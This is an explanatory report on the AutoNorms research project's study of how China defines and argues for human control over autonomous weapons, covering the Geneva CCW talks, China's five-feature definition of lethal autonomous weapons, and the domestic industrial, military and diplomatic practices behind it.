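# AutoNorms research on how China treats human control of AI weapons

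## The project, the Geneva talks and the idea that practices make norms

AutoNorms is a research project at the University of Southern Denmark that studies how weapons with artificial intelligence (AI) change what states treat as acceptable in war. Part of its work concerns China, which is among the largest developers of such weapons and has asked for a ban on some of them. In 2016, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations called for a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapon systems, like the one on blinding lasers, according to a 2018 analysis in Lawfare. China (2022) later proposed in a working paper that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Chinese developers have meanwhile kept adding autonomy to their weapons. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) lists several Chinese loitering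 munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that hover over an area and then dive into a target. They can reportedly fly on their own and identify and locate targets.

A government that behaves this way may be insincere, may use the term "autonomous weapon" in an unusual way, or may have institutions that disagree with each other. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, the main AutoNorms study of China, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) argue that China understands the term narrowly and that groups inside the country pull its position in different directions.

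Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, leads AutoNorms and directs the Center for War Studies, which hosts it. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, gave the project just under €1.5 million (Ruigrok, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*). Work began in August 2020. The original plan was to compare the United States, China, Japan and Russia across four settings: the military, international politics, "dual-use" technology with civilian and military uses, and the popular imagination (Center for War Studies, 2023). The project's official progress report, *Transforming Norms Research through Practices* (CORDIS), covers the period to January 2025 and adds France and India.

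Guangyu Qiao-Franco leads the work on China. She was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for War Studies when the 2023 paper came out. She is now an assistant professor of international relations at Radboud University in the Netherlands and an honorary senior researcher for AutoNorms, according to Radboud University's *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*. She was also on the team of AutoPractices, a follow-on project under Bode that ran from June 2024 to December 2025. Its aim, according to the Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* page, was to translate the AutoNorms findings "into political practice".

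### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The debate there began in 2014 and has continued since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In the past such groups did preparatory work for negotiating new law, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Bode and colleagues described the talks as stalled in early 2023, with a substantial group of states wanting a ban and a smaller group, including Russia and the United States, resisting any binding rules.

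The only tangible result by then was a list of 11 Guiding Principles from 2019, which are not legally binding and which supporters of a ban consider weak. The consensus rule can also make a declaration of support less meaningful, because a government that expects others to block a treaty can speak in favour of it in Geneva with little risk to its own weapons programmes.

Much of the disagreement is about terms. AutoNorms researchers use the International Committee of the Red Cross's broad definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some weapons that may qualify are decades old. The official term in the UN talks is "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), but states have never agreed on what it covers. China's definition has five features and is much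 narrower than the Red Cross's.

"Human–machine interaction", the subject of one of the Guiding Principles, means how people and a weapon system divide tasks and decisions, from design to use. "Human control" is people's ability to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Nearly every government says it wants human control, but governments differ over at which stage people must exercise it. In the Radboud University interview *When AI Pulls the Trigger*, Qiao-Franco explains that for the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, people can exercise control while developing and testing a weapon, which may then "press the button" itself. Other states insist that only a commander may press it.

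Military writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must approve an attack before the system carries it out. A person "on the loop" watches a system that will attack unless the person stops it. Neither phrase covers how well the operator can judge the attack. Bode and colleagues draw three conditions for meaningful control from research on how people work with machines: operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. Someone who approves an attack based only on a symbol on a screen may be in the loop without meeting any of these conditions.

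### From a design choice to a norm

AutoNorms defines a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not anyone has written it down. Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for norms in public forums where diplomats negotiate and sign texts. Bode argues that this approach starts too late. Armies used landmines for decades before governments negotiated a convention on them, and by then soldiers and engineers had formed their own ideas of ordinary use. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) makes the same point about LAWS. Diplomats discuss them as a future problem, even though autonomous technologies already in service have shaped how states think about human control.

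The account starts with practices, which are patterned actions in a social setting, such as designing a weapon, training its crew or operating it. These practices involve value judgements even when the people carrying them out see only a technical problem. For example, engineers decide how broad to make a weapon's target profile, the description it compares with what its sensors detect, which may consist of a weight, a sound or a radar signature. A broader profile makes the weapon miss fewer real targets but also match more objects that nobody meant to hit. Engineers who set the breadth are therefore deciding which error is worse, and the people who could be hit have no say in it. Setting the number of seconds an operator has to object to an attack is a similar decision, because it determines how much of a check the operator can be.

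As militaries keep buying, teaching and using the same type of system, the arrangement stops looking like a choice. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) describes this "normality" as part of how norms come about. What people do repeatedly becomes what they expect, and then what they consider the proper way to do the job. Bode calls this functional or procedural appropriateness and separates it from moral rightness. The example she gave Ruigrok was slavery, which was once a norm in the sense that people treated it as normal and fitting, although it is now thoroughly condemned.

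No parliament or conference has to approve any of this, and much of it happens in places closed to the public. By the time diplomats discuss human control, an understanding of it is already in use. According to CORDIS, governments in the GGE have dealt with existing systems in three ways: some ignored them, some said that weapons with a human operator fall outside the topic, and some praised them as "best practices". The United States was in the last group, citing the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of appropriate human–machine interaction.

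### The case of air defence

The project has worked this argument out in most detail for air defence. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces the history back to the 1960s, when militaries came to believe that their existing defences could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Designers responded by automating more and more tasks. The American Phalanx, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale can all track and target automatically. In the Crotale, software picks the sensor, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice. By one 2017 estimate, 89 states operated air defence systems of some type.

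Bode finds that automation made the operator's role both smaller and harder. People who used to run the engagement now supervise it. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods, and then often have only a couple of seconds to allow or refuse an attack. Because the system also recognises targets by itself, its workings are difficult to follow, and operators can misread what it is doing. The procedure still requires a human decision, but the operator has little chance of checking whether the system has identified the target correctly.

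Bode and her co-author Tom Watts drew their evidence from five accidents: the shooting down of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020) and two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which air defences hit friendly forces. Bode says problems of human–machine interaction were a factor in such failures. These cases can show how control breaks down, but they reveal little about how often it does, or about the engagements in which an operator correctly held fire. Bode told Ruigrok that they chose accidents because militaries keep the working of these systems secret, and more people talk and more reports appear after a serious failure.

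The project concludes from this history that a norm has already emerged under which people have a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and that role is seen as normal. Bode is a little more careful in the 2025 paper, writing that the decision to build autonomy into air defence "appears to accept" a smaller role for humans.

### Is a common practice already a norm?

One objection is that a common practice only proves a habit. Many drivers exceed the speed limit without believing that they ought to. A navy may give its operators ten seconds to respond because the missile arrives in ten seconds, and it might give them a minute if it could.

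International lawyers base a version of this objection on the rule that a practice becomes customary law only if states generally follow it and accept it as law. Bode concedes that the practices she studies fail this test, because they are neither uniform nor widespread enough and states do not consistently claim that a legal rule underlies them. She responds by distinguishing the international legal order from a wider normative order. A social norm can guide what militaries build and do without becoming law, and it can still influence how governments interpret existing law.

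That deals with the lawyers. For the drivers, the answer depends on her broader concept of a norm. If designers, instructors and commanders all treat a ten-second veto as the competent way to run an air defence battery, they share a standard for doing the job well and will see proposals for a different arrangement as unrealistic. On this view, they need not think the standard is morally good.

The reply is reasonable, but if every established routine counts as a norm, then finding a routine is the same as finding a norm, and the theory can hardly be disproved. It needs evidence that people use the practice as a standard for judging what is appropriate. The American statements about Phalanx and Aegis are such evidence, since they present existing weapons as examples of how things should be. The silence of other delegations is much weaker support, because a government may say nothing about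 its air defences either because it takes them for granted or because it wants to keep them secret.

### What the 2023 paper asks

Qiao-Franco and Bode apply this approach to China. They ask what China understands by human–machine interaction, and how it can repeatedly support a legal ban on LAWS while promoting a narrow idea of them that excludes the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". They find "many shades of grey" in the Chinese view, which they attribute to competing practices among Chinese actors in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. They argue that these practices produce different understandings of human control and machine autonomy, and that the official position reflects the resulting tension.

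The China paper brings something new to research on norms by looking inside the state. It examines how ideas of what is appropriate begin and conflict in separate domestic settings, whereas the air defence work treats militaries in different countries as taking part in one broad trend. Qiao-Franco and Bode hope that looking inside the state will also help negotiators find a way out of the stalemate in Geneva.

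A 2018 Lawfare analysis described "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's diplomacy and a preference for keeping options open. On that reading, the vagueness is deliberate and benefits someone in Beijing, whereas Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute it to domestic competition, so nobody need have planned it. Both explanations can be partly true, and AutoNorms researchers have themselves given strategic reasons. Bode and colleagues, including Qiao-Franco, wrote that Chinese concern about autonomous weapons is mainly geopolitical, and that a ban could help hold back better-equipped adversaries, above all the United States. The explanations differ most in their predictions. Strategic ambiguity should change when relations with Washington change, while ambiguity caused by domestic competition should change as the ministries, companies and military institutions involved gain or lose influence.

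AutoNorms team members attend UN meetings as observers and talk to diplomats on the sidelines. They also join closed expert sessions, where participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and read policy documents, company press releases and technical brochures. An online forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes a passage that mentions interviews with Chinese delegates to the GGE. The post doesn't name its source, but the passage appears to come from the 2023 paper. While observing the talks, Bode and colleagues noticed that the Chinese delegation showed no clear sense of urgency about a binding treaty.

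The team cannot watch Chinese military exercises. The theory gives the greatest weight to what designers and operators do out of public sight, and for China this is the part outsiders can document least. The researchers can say a good deal about how Chinese officials and companies talk about human control, but they have to infer how much control an operator in the People's Liberation Army has over a weapon in use.

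## How China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons works

Outsiders cannot watch the exercises, but they can read China's submissions to the CCW. Between 2016 and 2022, Chinese diplomats kept calling for a ban, but their definition of what it should cover became more precise and much narrower.

### From a legal gap to two categories

In December 2016, the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) called on states to agree first on a definition that strictly described the human role, and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague. China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, considered them incapable of proportionate decisions, which weigh expected harm to civilians against military gain, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. It argued that the legal reviews many states conduct before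 using new weapons vary from state to state and bind nobody. It therefore supported a binding protocol, similar to the 1995 one on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap".

A second paper, from April 2018, introduced the five features. Kania (2018) points out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that it omitted the earlier call for a protocol. But a few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the same day.

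The 2018 paper also added one of China's earlier worries to the definition. In 2016 China feared that autonomous weapons would fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and from 2018 a weapon had to kill indiscriminately to count as a LAWS.

In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that people must control weapons in general and that states must work to ensure "human suspension at any time". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) combined the two ideas. "Unacceptable" autonomous weapons have the five features, and states could prohibit them on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous, but people always control them, can suspend them at any time, and use them in line with international humanitarian law, the law governing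 conduct in war. Each state would choose its own measures to regulate these, based on its "national situation".

This changed the status of weapons that have only some of the features. Under the 2018 definition they were not LAWS, so a treaty on LAWS would not have covered them. Since 2022 they can count as autonomous weapons that need regulation. However, the 2022 paper has no rule for weapons that fall between its two categories. One example is a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but that attacks only tanks and never learns anything new. It is not clearly unacceptable, because it lacks two of the five features, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

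### A ban on use

In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked the Chinese delegation what its ban would cover. According to *Report on Activities* by the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018), the delegation replied that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of 26 countries that supported a ban.

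The reply fits the 2016 paper, in which China asked for a protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS". The 2022 wording is less clear, because China spoke of prohibiting "such weapons systems" without specifying use, development or both. It did ask states for more "self-restraint" in research and development, but this is voluntary and appears in the passage on acceptable weapons. The blinding-laser protocol also suggests a ban on use, since it forbids states to use or transfer the lasers but not to develop or produce them.

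Bode and colleagues describe China's position more generously, writing that it supported a global agreement "not to develop" fully autonomous weapons. They cite the foreign ministry's 2021 paper. In the English text, the ministry appeals for self-restraint in research and demands human control, but does not propose an agreement against development. On the evidence up to 2022, China proposed a ban on use and never clearly widened it. Under such a ban, a government could design, test and stockpile the forbidden weapon, and other governments would find out only in a war whether it kept its promise not to use it.

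### The five features

**Lethality** means a sufficient lethal payload and a way to deliver it. Almost any armed drone meets this criterion, but a reconnaissance drone does not, however autonomous it is. China argued in 2022 that a discussion going beyond lethality would be contrary to the goal of the CCW. That is hard to reconcile with China's own model, the ban on blinding lasers, because those weapons injure people without killing them. According to *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018), the Red Cross told delegates in April 2018 that lethality was not a relevant factor and that "use of force" was more consistent with existing law. Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had also begun to see the word "lethal" as unhelpful.

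**Autonomy** means that there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task". Because this covers the entire process, a weapon doesn't qualify if a person takes part at any stage, for example by confirming the target. Whether a weapon qualifies also depends on when the task begins. If it begins with the order to launch, a person has always intervened and hardly any weapon could qualify, but if it begins after launch, many existing missiles might.

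The third feature is the **impossibility of termination**, which means there is no way to stop the weapon once it has started. Kania pointed out that a failsafe that shuts the system down after a malfunction would be enough to exclude it from the definition. Neither the 2018 nor the 2022 wording covers a stop command that exists but fails, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio link. Switzerland argued in 2018 that states should not exclude a weapon merely because it has an off switch.

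**Indiscriminate killing** means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This describes a weapon that makes no distinctions at all. A weapon that targets armoured vehicles but often mistakes buses for them is still choosing among targets, so it would probably not meet this criterion, even though it might kill a great many civilians.

**Evolution** means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". A target-recognition program trained on millions of images and then frozen before deployment would not evolve in this sense, because it learns nothing in the field. The definition also leaves unclear whether the expectations are the designer's or the operator's. China accepted in 2022 that autonomy and evolution needed more specific criteria.

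Each extra condition can only make the banned group smaller. A government can keep a weapon outside the ban by giving it just one of good human control, accurate targeting or predictable software, and a stop button is probably the easiest option. The text leaves a little room for a broader ban. China introduced the list with "include but not limited to" and wrote that weapons with "all of the five" clearly pose humanitarian risks, which, strictly read, does not prevent states from banning a weapon with four features. But China offered its blinding-laser model only for weapons with all five.

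### A munition that can be called off

In this example, an operator launches a loitering munition towards a stretch of road. It circles, compares what its camera detects with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, chooses a match and dives. The operator watches a video feed and can call off the attack, but does not have to approve it. The table compares this munition with the same munition without a recall link and with a simple anti-personnel landmine.

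| Test | Munition with recall | Munition without recall | Simple landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout the task | Probably not | Yes, after launch | Yes, once laid |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | Usually |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |
| All five features | No | No | No |
| Red Cross definition | Yes | Yes | Arguably |

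The first munition clearly has only one of the five features. Its autonomy is debatable, because an operator who watches and does nothing has arguably not intervened, but the recall link puts it outside the definition either way. Under the 2022 scheme, it would be acceptable if its users could keep it under control and within the law.

Under the Red Cross definition, by contrast, the munition is an autonomous weapon, because once the operator has chosen the road, the software chooses the vehicle and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. If the munition had to wait for approval of each target, it would fall outside this definition too. The same model may offer both modes, so it is hard for outsiders to establish which was used in a particular attack. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human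 control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and Bode and colleagues think the truth is hard to verify.

The landmine has four of the five features and falls outside the definition only because it does not learn. A weapon with all five would be something like a mine that moved around, taught itself new abilities, attacked whatever it met and could not be switched off. No known weapon fits that description. The fourth and fifth features are also hard to combine, since a machine that learns from its surroundings would normally start to respond differently to different conditions. It could learn to move and hide without learning to spare anyone, but it is hard to see why an army would want such a weapon. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because its command culture strongly emphasizes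 central control.

Kania also found a much broader concept in the PLA's dictionary of military terms. Its 2011 entry for "artificial intelligence weapon" covers weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes its targets cannot be a LAWS under the diplomats' definition. The contrast shows that Chinese institutions had a broader category available, but it does not prove bad faith, because the two terms serve different purposes and the dictionary is old.

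### What the ban would add to existing law

International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target could hardly be used in any other way. China's ban would therefore cover only weapons that armies cannot lawfully use.

China's definition undercuts the reasons it gave in 2016. The "legal gap" concerned weapons whose compliance with the law was uncertain, such as a munition that usually recognises armoured vehicles but might fail in a crowded town. The legality of such a weapon under existing law is hard to settle because it depends so much on where and how a commander uses it. The definition's five features exclude these weapons and cover only those whose legal status is already clear.

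An explicit ban could still have some value because it would spare governments an argument about each new system and stigmatize the whole class. It would add a good deal if it also covered development, since rules on attacks do not stop anyone from building a weapon, but China's proposal did not clearly cover development. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the states that opposed a new instrument argued at a GGE meeting in autumn 2021 that existing law was sufficient. China disagreed, but its proposed rule would have changed little for those states.

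### Is the threshold too high?

Bode and colleagues say the definition is conceptually clear but sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. They contrast it with those of other supporters of a ban, who prefer to start from autonomy and human control. Pakistan, for example, said in 2018 that any system able to kill without human input should count as a LAWS.

Chinese GGE delegates interviewed by Qiao-Franco and Bode do not accept that the definition is narrow. They expect rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the ban is meant for the near future, much as the blinding-laser protocol came before armies had adopted such lasers as a standard weapon.

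There is a good case for this approach. China argued that much of the technology has civilian uses, and that the broader the discussion, the harder it is to reach any result. That is a serious concern in a forum that works by consensus. China was also not alone in focusing on the extreme case. Pytlak recorded that Italy wanted to discuss only fully autonomous weapons, and that Belgium, like China, referred to some kind of stop button.

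But the delegates' reply addresses only part of the objection. If weapons without oversight arrive soon, they will have the second feature and perhaps the third. They need not be indiscriminate or evolve beyond expectations, and an advanced military would have good reasons to prevent both. The delegates' definition would not cover a fully autonomous American drone that accurately picked out Chinese radar vehicles, though this is what they say they fear. The narrow proposal also failed to win over opponents. Wareham reported that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any negotiation of new law at the meeting where China presented its five features.

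Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found a similar difficulty across the official definitions of states and international organisations. The definitions focus on different aspects of the weapons, so they lead to different approaches to the legal and ethical problems and make it harder to agree on regulation. For example, two governments can both support a ban on "autonomous weapons" but define the term so differently that their bans would cover almost none of the same weapons.

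### Who answers for the acceptable weapons

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues that the cumulative test, which China had not changed through the 2025 talks, leaves room outside the ban for weapons that a person merely supervises. Humanitarian law requires commanders to answer for violations, and Mako thinks responsibility becomes considerably harder to assign when a system has substantial autonomy and only some "appropriate" human involvement.

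Suppose a loitering munition mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, and the operator has four seconds to notice the error but misses it. The commander relied on a weapon that had passed its tests, and the engineers who wrote the target profile were not there. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in 2021 that humans bear final responsibility and that states should establish ways to hold them accountable, but it did not specify whether the commander, the operator or the engineers should be held responsible in a case like this.

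Any country with supervised weapons will face this difficulty, which does not come from China's definition. Mako acknowledges that other major powers also disclose little about the systems they are building. The 1977 protocol, to which China is a party, requires it to review new weapons, but outsiders learn almost nothing about how it does so. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* notes that China does not publish detailed review procedures comparable to those of many Western states, although its National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties. In 2016 China gave the weakness of national reviews as a reason for negotiating a new protocol, but under its 2022 proposal, the loitering munition and most other autonomous weapons would depend on measures that each government chooses for itself.

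## The domestic practices behind China's position

If each government sets its own rules for "acceptable" weapons, those rules depend largely on who inside the country writes them. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to four areas of activity: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy.

### Industrial plans and ethics rules

In the economy, the main actors are the State Council (China's cabinet), the ministries under it and the technology companies. Bode and colleagues point to a series of industrial plans, including "Made in China 2025" from 2015 and the New Generation AI Development Plan from 2017. The 2017 plan is a general AI strategy with a military part. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese writing on the subject, the State Council wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and made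 joining civilian and military AI one of the plan's six key tasks.

These plans favour machine autonomy. Officials who have promised to make China a leading AI power have little reason to want a treaty that could restrict image recognition or automatic navigation, and companies that sell these technologies have little reason to want one either. This interest shows in the diplomatic texts, where China cited the technology's civilian uses as a reason to keep the discussion in Geneva narrow. Bode and colleagues think the investment and technical momentum may make the move towards autonomy impossible to stop, even if China intends to ban autonomous weapons.

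China's practices in science and technology push both away from human control and towards it. Chinese researchers have made rapid progress in areas such as image recognition, which a military can use to find targets. But as AI products spread through daily life, their harms became more visible, and policymakers responded with ethics documents. Bode and colleagues cite principles for "responsible AI" and a white paper on standards, both from 2019, and guidelines from 2020 for a national system of AI standards. They read these as steps towards keeping AI under human control.

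In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), Qiao-Franco and Rongsheng Zhu trace such rules to a fairly stable circle of people from government, universities and companies, who developed shared concerns by working on the same problems. Government officials cultivated and led this circle, so the ethics rules did not come from outside critics of the industrial plans. The state both promotes and restrains AI, and it can decide how far the restraint goes.

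Bode and colleagues leave open whether the civilian restraints will extend to the military, and they question how well the authorities apply them in civilian life. Applying them to weapons would also be difficult in practice. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program can usually take an hour to order another test. A standard written for that situation would not help an air defence crew with a few seconds to stop an attack.

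### How civilian AI reaches the PLA

China links its civilian and military sectors through military-civil fusion, a policy of joining their research, industry and procurement. This reverses the approach of Deng Xiaoping, who from 1978 encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and under Xi Jinping it became a central policy for using civilian technology to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It is also meant to expose the state arms companies to competition. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but the policy's aims have stayed the same, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

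McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out who supplies the PLA with AI. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and read the notices, and checked a subset by hand. The notices named 1,560 contract winners. The researchers looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by how they described their own ownership.

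Of the 338, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report being state-owned. Two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. But state-owned enterprises won the most money, at $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the vendors and $43.4 million for the research institutions. Their average contract was worth over four times the vendors' average. The most successful vendor was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system and one for a decision-support system.

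Companies outside the traditional arms industry supply the PLA with AI, mostly through small contracts, while the state firms keep the larger ones. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused this. Their notices begin sixteen years after the policy did, so they cannot compare the periods before and after it. They also classify companies as outside the traditional industry generously, because they rely on what the companies disclose, and they expect many to have informal or hidden ties to the state. The data contain no classified contracts, and the disclosed value of all the notices, $535.5 million, is a small fraction of Chinese military spending.

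The larger gap for the argument about norms is that contract counts show only that products are moving into the military. A company may give its civilian customers a way to overrule the software but leave that feature out of a military order because the PLA never asked for it.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, and concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably for experiments. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne platforms at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise camouflaged people, or to help missiles tell targets from background clutter.

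Most of the targeting requests dealt with finding, locating and tracking targets, and few with later steps such as assessing the damage after a strike. This would fit a military that wants software to prepare an attack and a person to order it. But Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Human control as AutoNorms understands it requires an operator who can question the system's output. Commanders who install a system because they doubt their officers' judgement are unlikely to encourage those officers to overrule it.

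The study provides less evidence about weapons themselves. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later reports. Their interpretation will also be hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

### The armed forces

In defence, the actors are PLA officers, military academics and engineers at state arms companies. The PLA describes its modernisation as moving from machinery to networks and data, and finally to AI, or "intelligentised" warfare. The PLA aims to gather huge amounts of data, analyse them faster than the enemy can, and strike the weak points in the enemy's system of sensors, communications and command. This emphasis on speed favours autonomy, since every human approval takes time.

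Chinese military writing mostly supports the change. *The US Factor* covers 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, most of them by people at military institutes, universities and companies. The articles overwhelmingly call for urgent action. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University warned that a military that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because a war may not leave it enough time. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, among the few sceptics, think hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles do not state official policy, and the sample probably makes the consensus look stronger than it is, because people who choose to write about "intelligent" warfare tend to believe in it.

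China's military hardware supports the same conclusion. Bode and colleagues mention attack and reconnaissance drones such as the CH-4 and the Divine Eagle, and robots armed with machine guns at Chinese trade shows. According to The Decoder, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets at a military parade in September 2025. In March 2026, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated a swarm system called Atlas. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that one operator directed up to 96 drones, and that the algorithms were said to let the drones identify targets and divide tasks among themselves.

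If each of the 96 drones found a target and the operator spent five seconds on each, approving them all would take eight minutes. An operator with less time would have to approve targets in batches or let the swarm proceed and watch for mistakes. The company's demonstration shows what the industry is offering, but it does not establish how the PLA would use such a system.

In defence, the Chinese Communist Party also has a strong reason to keep people in charge, because it controls the PLA directly and intends to keep doing so. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, finds that the PLA considers the same ethical problems as other militaries, such as accountability, but that its overriding problem is how to benefit from autonomous systems while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. Metcalf calls this "squaring the circle".

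Party control requires weapons that obey the Party's orders, while the control that humanitarian lawyers have in mind requires someone who can recognise an ambulance and stop the attack. A drone that always follows orders but often misidentifies vehicles would meet only the first requirement. When Chinese officials say that weapons must stay under human control, they may mean either kind of control or both.

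Chinese experts also have technical doubts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) describes their worries about building trustworthy AI, the PLA's standards and testing, and keeping communications open in a major war. Most of these are reasons for caution, but the last could lead to more autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link must either abort its mission or continue without human control. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* (2023) found that most Chinese analysts considered the PLA still far from any revolutionary use of AI.

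Very little is public about the rules the PLA applies to itself. Bode and colleagues found no publicly accessible law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and only limited information on whether the military was developing any. The foreign ministry's demand for "human suspension at any time" comes from a diplomatic paper, and it is not clear whether this binds anyone who designs or operates weapons. The United States has a vague but public equivalent, a Pentagon directive that since 2012 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Mako notes that some Chinese programmes reportedly keep a person in the loop for the final decision to attack. In his view, China's centralised system could in theory impose one legal standard on the whole arms industry, but the pressure to develop AI quickly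 works against this.

### The view from the foreign ministry

Chinese diplomats have the most reason to speak for human control, partly because of the United States. Bode and colleagues write that Chinese analysts came to see the United States as the leader in military AI and robotics after watching American forces defeat Iraq quickly in the first Gulf War and later use drones across the Middle East. In its 2021 position paper, the foreign ministry warned that advanced states could use AI weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony".

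The theme continued in March 2026, when Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, responded to reports that the US military had used AI extensively in its offensives against Venezuela and Iran. According to TRT World, he said China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", and he criticised giving algorithms power over life and death.

China also gains from looking responsible, since calling for global rules on AI can help a government get a say in them. In *Hoe China jojoot met AI*, an interview in the Leiden University newspaper Mare, Qiao-Franco says that in 2016 China was one of the first countries to call for the safe use of military AI. She adds that China lobbied in the UN Human Rights Council to protect vulnerable groups from harmful effects of AI, which she finds striking because the council often criticises China.

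A government with only these motives would ask for a ban broad enough to cover the weapons Americans are likely to build. A ban based on the five features does not cover them. Something else must have narrowed it, and the obvious candidates are China's industrial plans and its weapons programmes. This is probably the best argument for studying China's domestic practices, as Qiao-Franco and Bode do.

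### Competing practices or deliberate ambiguity

The argument is inconclusive, because a single calculating government could have made the same trade-off. Its leaders may want to restrain the United States but want Chinese drones even more, and so choose a definition that sounds restrictive but requires them to give up nothing. Mako points out that the definition excludes many capabilities China is developing.

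Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, come closer to this view. They mapped the Chinese debate using official, military and academic sources and identified three principles. Chinese writers base ethics on the sovereignty of each state and reject universal standards; they understand human control as control led by the Party; and China uses ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation against national security. Qiao-Franco and Bode's account, by contrast, can explain the ambivalence without assuming that anyone planned it.

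The public evidence fits both explanations. The Chinese air force publicised its drone-swarm contest on the day the diplomats announced their support for a ban, which may mean that the two did not coordinate, or that nobody in Beijing saw a contradiction. The five features appeared in April 2018, nine months after the State Council's AI plan. Perhaps the industrial ministries had gained influence, or perhaps the leadership saw that China now had more to lose from a broad ban. Jiang's statement counts slightly against competition, since a spokesman for the armed forces was using the diplomats' language, but the PLA gives up little by endorsing human control as long as nobody defines it.

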